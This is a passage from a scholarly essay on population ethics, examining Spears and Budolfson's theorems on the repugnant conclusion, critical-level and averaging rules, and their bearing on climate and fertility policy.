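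### The 2024 article and the 2025 book

In the article, Adler favors the total rule over the critical-level rule if betterness depends only on individual gains and losses and if existence is comparable with nonexistence. He finds both premises plausible but does not claim to have established the second, so the article is consistent with the book, which leaves the choice between the two rules open.

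In the book, Adler asks which rules extend his method for fixed populations while letting analysts ignore unaffected people. Both rules meet these conditions, so his argument gives no reason to choose between them. An analyst can accept that argument while remaining unsure about the article's premises. The encyclopedia entry, published the same year as the book, also leaves the matter open. According to the entry, prioritarians can adopt many of the proposals for avoiding the repugnant conclusion, but all of them face serious objections.

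But an analyst who fully accepts the article's premises can't stay neutral and has to reject critical levels above zero. That also affects the book's discussion of infant deaths, where the case for saving the older child relies on such a level.

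## Spears and Budolfson on the repugnant conclusion and policy

Adler treats the repugnant conclusion as a drawback of his claims framework. In their 2021 article, Spears and Budolfson argue that this conclusion gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another, because every plausible ranking of populations leads to some version of it. Their argument depends on how we define the repugnant conclusion.

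### Adding people to an existing population

Economists usually define the repugnant conclusion as a comparison between two separate populations, one with excellent lives and one with barely good lives. Spears and Budolfson object that real choices never take this form, because every policy leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died.

Spears and Budolfson's broader definition allows for an unaffected group, which may be empty. Under it, a ranking leads to the repugnant conclusion if, however many excellent lives there are, adding enough barely good lives to some unaffected group would be better than adding the excellent ones. They also define a "very repugnant conclusion," in which any number of terrible lives are added with the barely good ones.

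Average utilitarianism avoids the conclusion on the usual definition but not on the broader one, as these invented numbers illustrate.

| Unaffected people | People added | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at −10 | 10 at 100 | −8.9 |
| 1,000 at −10 | 10,000 at 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 at 0.1 | 10 at 100 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 at 0.1 | 10,000 at 1 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 at 0.1 | 10,000 at 1 and 10 at −100 | 0.50 |

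In the first pair of rows, adding the barely good lives ranks higher because it raises a very low average. The other rows show that this result doesn't require the unaffected people to be suffering. The last row is a very repugnant case, since adding ten terrible lives and many barely good ones ranks above adding ten excellent lives. Arrhenius and colleagues note that the philosopher Bill Anglin pointed out in 1977 that averaging sometimes leads to the repugnant conclusion.

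Total utilitarianism sometimes avoids a repugnant choice that average utilitarianism makes. In an example from Spears and Budolfson, ten unaffected people have a wellbeing of −10 each, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Average wellbeing is −0.5 if we add the ten and about −0.01 if we add the 10,000, so average utilitarianism favors adding the 10,000. The totals are −10 and about −100, so total utilitarianism favors adding the ten.

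### The theorem

Spears and Budolfson prove that a ranking leads to the very repugnant conclusion if it meets three conditions:

- It is complete and transitive, and it doesn't depend on which person has which level of well-being.
- If enough people are at one level, the fate of a small group makes little difference. The population is then almost exactly as good as one of the same size with everyone at that level. They call this condition Aggregation.
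- Among populations in which everyone is equally well off, either a larger one at a higher positive level beats a smaller one at a lower positive level, or lives worth living always beat lives worse than not existing.

The last three rows of the table show how the proof works, starting with a very large unaffected group at 0.1. By Aggregation, adding the excellent lives produces a population about as good as one with everyone at 0.1. Adding some terrible lives and enough lives at 1 instead produces a population about as good as one with everyone at 1. The second population is larger and better off, so it is better.

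The theorem covers total and average utilitarianism, their prioritarian versions, and compromises between totals and averages. It doesn't cover rules with a critical level above zero, which fail the third condition. For example, if g is the square root and the critical level is 4, a hundred people at 3 score −26.8 and ten people at 1 score −10, so the smaller population is better under this rule even though its members are worse off.

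### The version that covers critical levels

To include these rules, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, so that the tiny benefits can go to people who exist anyway. Under critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 4, creating ten people at 100 adds 960 to the score. Creating ten people at −100 subtracts 1,040, but raising the wellbeing of 300,000 existing people by 0.01 each adds 3,000, so on this view it is better to create the ten miserable people and give the existing people the tiny benefit.

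Their second result is that every ranking with four basic properties leads to cases like this if it also satisfies a weak form of Aggregation. The ranking must be complete and transitive, must not depend on who has which level, must be continuous, and must count any change that benefits someone and harms nobody in a fixed population as an improvement. The weak form of Aggregation requires only that a slight gain for each member of a large enough majority can outweigh any advantage to a small group. Maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person, lacks the last basic property because it ignores gains to anyone else, but it leads to such cases too. If the worst-off person is at −200, maximin implies that raising them slightly justifies creating ten people at −100 instead of ten at 100.

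Neither result covers rankings like the one in Adler's example, where the smallest gain in knowledge outweighs any amount of pleasure. In their handbook chapter, Budolfson and Spears argue that such rankings have implications just as hard to accept. If opera is the superior good, one more minute of it for one person could justify giving everyone else a life of severe pain instead of a pleasant one.

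The results also assume that any two populations can be ranked. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears, 2024) relaxes that assumption. Its axioms about risk lead to summing rules with a set of critical levels, and one further axiom reduces the set to a single level.

### Whether the new cases are repugnant in the same way

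A supporter of averaging could object that these cases have little to do with Parfit's. In his case, the barely good lives are ranked higher because small amounts of well-being add up to a large total. Under averaging, they are ranked higher because they make the people already there, whose well-being is low, a smaller share of the population. Someone might find the first result repugnant but accept the second.

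Spears and Budolfson reply that if the original conclusion is enough to disqualify a ranking, then an otherwise identical conclusion with unaffected people in the background must be enough too. The existence of people in the distant past doesn't remove whatever seems wrong with creating barely good lives when excellent ones were possible. But this broader conclusion can't disqualify a ranking, since that would rule out every plausible ranking. So the original conclusion can't either, and avoiding it should not guide the choice of theory.

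The reply is convincing for anyone who accepts separability, because the usual and broader definitions are then equivalent. But supporters of averaging reject separability, so they can insist that the background matters. Their position is still awkward, because many people find Parfit's case repugnant without first asking who else has ever lived.

The argument against critical levels seems weaker. A supporter of critical levels can accept that many tiny gains to existing people outweigh a few large losses, while denying that creating barely good lives makes the world better. The second result shows that critical-level rules allow extreme trade-offs, but these differ from the one critical levels are meant to block.

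Spears and Budolfson don't say which theory we should adopt instead. They suggest that separability may favor critical-level rules, with the level at zero or higher, and that a rule giving less weight to better-off people may have advantages for climate policy.

### The joint statement

In April 2021, the journal *Utilitas* published Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, the joint statement that Spears and Budolfson signed and Adler did not. It cites Adler's 2009 article among works that see the impossibility theorems as arguments for accepting the conclusion. The signatories agree on three points:

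- A theory can be adequate even if it leads to the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of a theory matter and may prove decisive.

They neither endorse nor reject the conclusion, and they take no position on whether avoiding it is desirable. They disagree about the reasons for their shared view. For example, some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, while others doubt that "a life worth living" is well defined.

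The statement is therefore weaker than the claim in Spears and Budolfson's article. A signatory can still count the repugnant conclusion against a theory, as long as they don't automatically reject the theory for it. Cato, for example, had signed the statement, and five months later Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, described avoiding the conclusion as a well-established goal. The statement also isn't a survey, so it doesn't show how common the signatories' shared view is among specialists.

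### How close compromise theories come to totals

In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) use the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion in their argument. They examine two rules under which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows. One multiplies average well-being by 1 − e^(−N/k), where N is the number of people and k determines how quickly the value of extra lives falls. The other gives each person slightly less weight than the next worse-off person.

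They imagine a long and prosperous human history, with 120 billion past people at level 1, a billion people at level 2 and a trillion future people at level 10. Level 2 represents an excellent life by today's standards, such as a happy professor's in a rich country. They assume that adding one more life at level 2, without affecting anyone else, would not make this history worse. The first rule gives this result only if k is at least 2.35 trillion. With k that large, the rule behaves much like a total rule unless populations are very large.

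The table compares people at level 100 with people at level 1, using the lowest settings that pass this test. The middle column gives Spears and Budolfson's results, and the last column follows from the same formulas.

| Rule | Lives at 1 needed to match ten billion at 100 | Lives at 100 that no number at 1 can outscore |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1 trillion | no such number |
| First compromise rule | 1.30 trillion | about 24 billion |
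| Second compromise rule | 1.13 trillion | about 45 billion |

Spears and Stefánsson conclude that anyone who finds total utilitarianism repugnant should find these rules repugnant too. This conclusion is persuasive for Parfit's population of ten billion, but the last column shows that the rules still differ sharply from total utilitarianism when the excellent population is a few times larger.

Spears and Budolfson call their results suggestive. A supporter of these rules could avoid the results by limiting how much value one person's well-being can contribute. The calculation also doesn't count against critical-level rules, since with a low critical level we can favor adding the extra professor and still reject the repugnant conclusion.

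### Whether climate policy depends on the theory

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between total and average well-being "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach." Arrhenius and colleagues quote this warning and offer two replies.

The first is that all plausible theories may recommend the same policy. Politics limits how fast countries can cut emissions, and governments may have to choose between broad options. Suppose warming lowers average well-being enough to justify the fastest feasible cuts. If it also prevents many good lives, total utilitarians have a further reason to want those cuts, but no faster cuts are feasible. Budolfson and Spears acknowledge that whether climate policy works this way is an empirical question.

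The second reply is that the impossibility theorems allow populations of unlimited size. Arrhenius and colleagues argue that, for populations within realistic limits, a ranking can avoid the repugnant conclusion and satisfy limited versions of the other requirements. The ranking is incomplete, though, so it may leave some pairs of policies unranked.

An earlier study that Budolfson and Spears co-authored seems to support the opposite conclusion. Scovronick and colleagues used a leading climate-economy model to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in today's dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Replacing the UN's low population projection with its high one raised their estimate for 2025 by 85% under a total rule and by 5% under an average rule. The estimate rises more under the total rule because that rule takes into account how many people warming will harm.

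Budolfson and Spears reconcile the findings by pointing out that the best policy under either rule was stronger than what governments were doing, and very likely stronger than was politically feasible. The ideal carbon tax can differ between the two rules even though both imply that governments should cut emissions as fast as they can.

This works only if the feasible limit is below what both rules recommend. A government that can set its carbon tax precisely still has to choose between the rules. Budolfson and Spears also say that all plausible theories will recommend complete decarbonization by 2150. But under the 2017 study's lowest population projection, the total rule never recommended complete decarbonization at the model's standard discount rate. The agreement therefore depends partly on how many people there will be.

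### Whether a larger population would be better

Outside climate policy, it may seem obvious that total utilitarians favor larger populations while average utilitarians don't. Budolfson and Spears reply that average utilitarians should count everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion past people had an average well-being of 10, and we can choose between two futures:

| Future people | Their well-being | Total for all time | Average for all time |
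|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 50 | 1,500 billion | 13.6 |
| 20 billion | 45 | 1,900 billion | 15.8 |

The larger future is better on both measures, although everyone in it is worse off than the people in the smaller one. This result depends on future people being better off than past people, which Budolfson and Spears expect because of long-run gains in health, income and literacy. It also doesn't imply that the two theories would rank the same population size highest if many were available.

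The result also depends on the kind of average. Scovronick and colleagues took the average well-being in each period and added up the discounted averages, so past people had no effect. The smaller future here would be better on that measure. They concluded that whether lower population growth improves overall well-being depends on the ethical theory.

### Fertility policy and warming

Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, ask whether governments could limit warming by reducing births. They model an extreme case in which birth and death rates everywhere move immediately to levels at which each generation just replaces itself. The world would still have over 9 billion people in 2060, because the many girls alive today will grow up and have children. Without other climate policies, peak warming would fall only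 from 7.1 to 6.4 °C.

No government could change birth rates that quickly. Fertility has the most room to fall in sub-Saharan Africa, where emissions per person are low. Surveys show that women in high-fertility countries generally want large families, so better access to contraception might not reduce births much.

*Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?* is more favorable to population policy, presenting evidence that lower fertility can raise income per person and reduce emissions at the same time. Budolfson and Spears accept that larger populations emit more, and would welcome development policies that also lowered fertility, but they expect the effect on temperature to be small. In a later working paper, *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues 2023), they and their co-authors again found that the climate benefit of a smaller population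 is small, and insignificant next to other effects of population growth.

The 2017 study is mainly about how strict climate policy should be for a given population path, while the fertility study is mainly about whether changing that path could do most of what is needed to limit climate change. Population policy could be worthwhile even if it did less than that. Scovronick and colleagues estimated that slower population growth would save billions of dollars a year in near-term climate costs under the total rule.

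### When the theories disagree

For policies on which the theories might disagree, Budolfson and Spears propose testing a range of ethical assumptions, much as economists already test different discount rates. They suggest scoring each outcome by this formula:

(u − c) × n^a

Here n is the number of people, c is the critical level, and u is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For utilitarians, u is the average. Setting a to 0 ranks outcomes by the average, setting it to 1 gives a total or critical-level rule, and values in between give compromises between the two.

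For example, we can compare 10 billion people at level 10 with 12 billion at level 9. With c at 0, the larger population is better only if a is above about 0.58. With c at 5, the smaller population is better for every value of a from 0 to 1. Here the test identifies the ethical disagreement that matters, but policymakers still have to take a side. Kuruc and colleagues found that different theories often recommend the same policies, but they concede that this "will surely fail to hold" for some.
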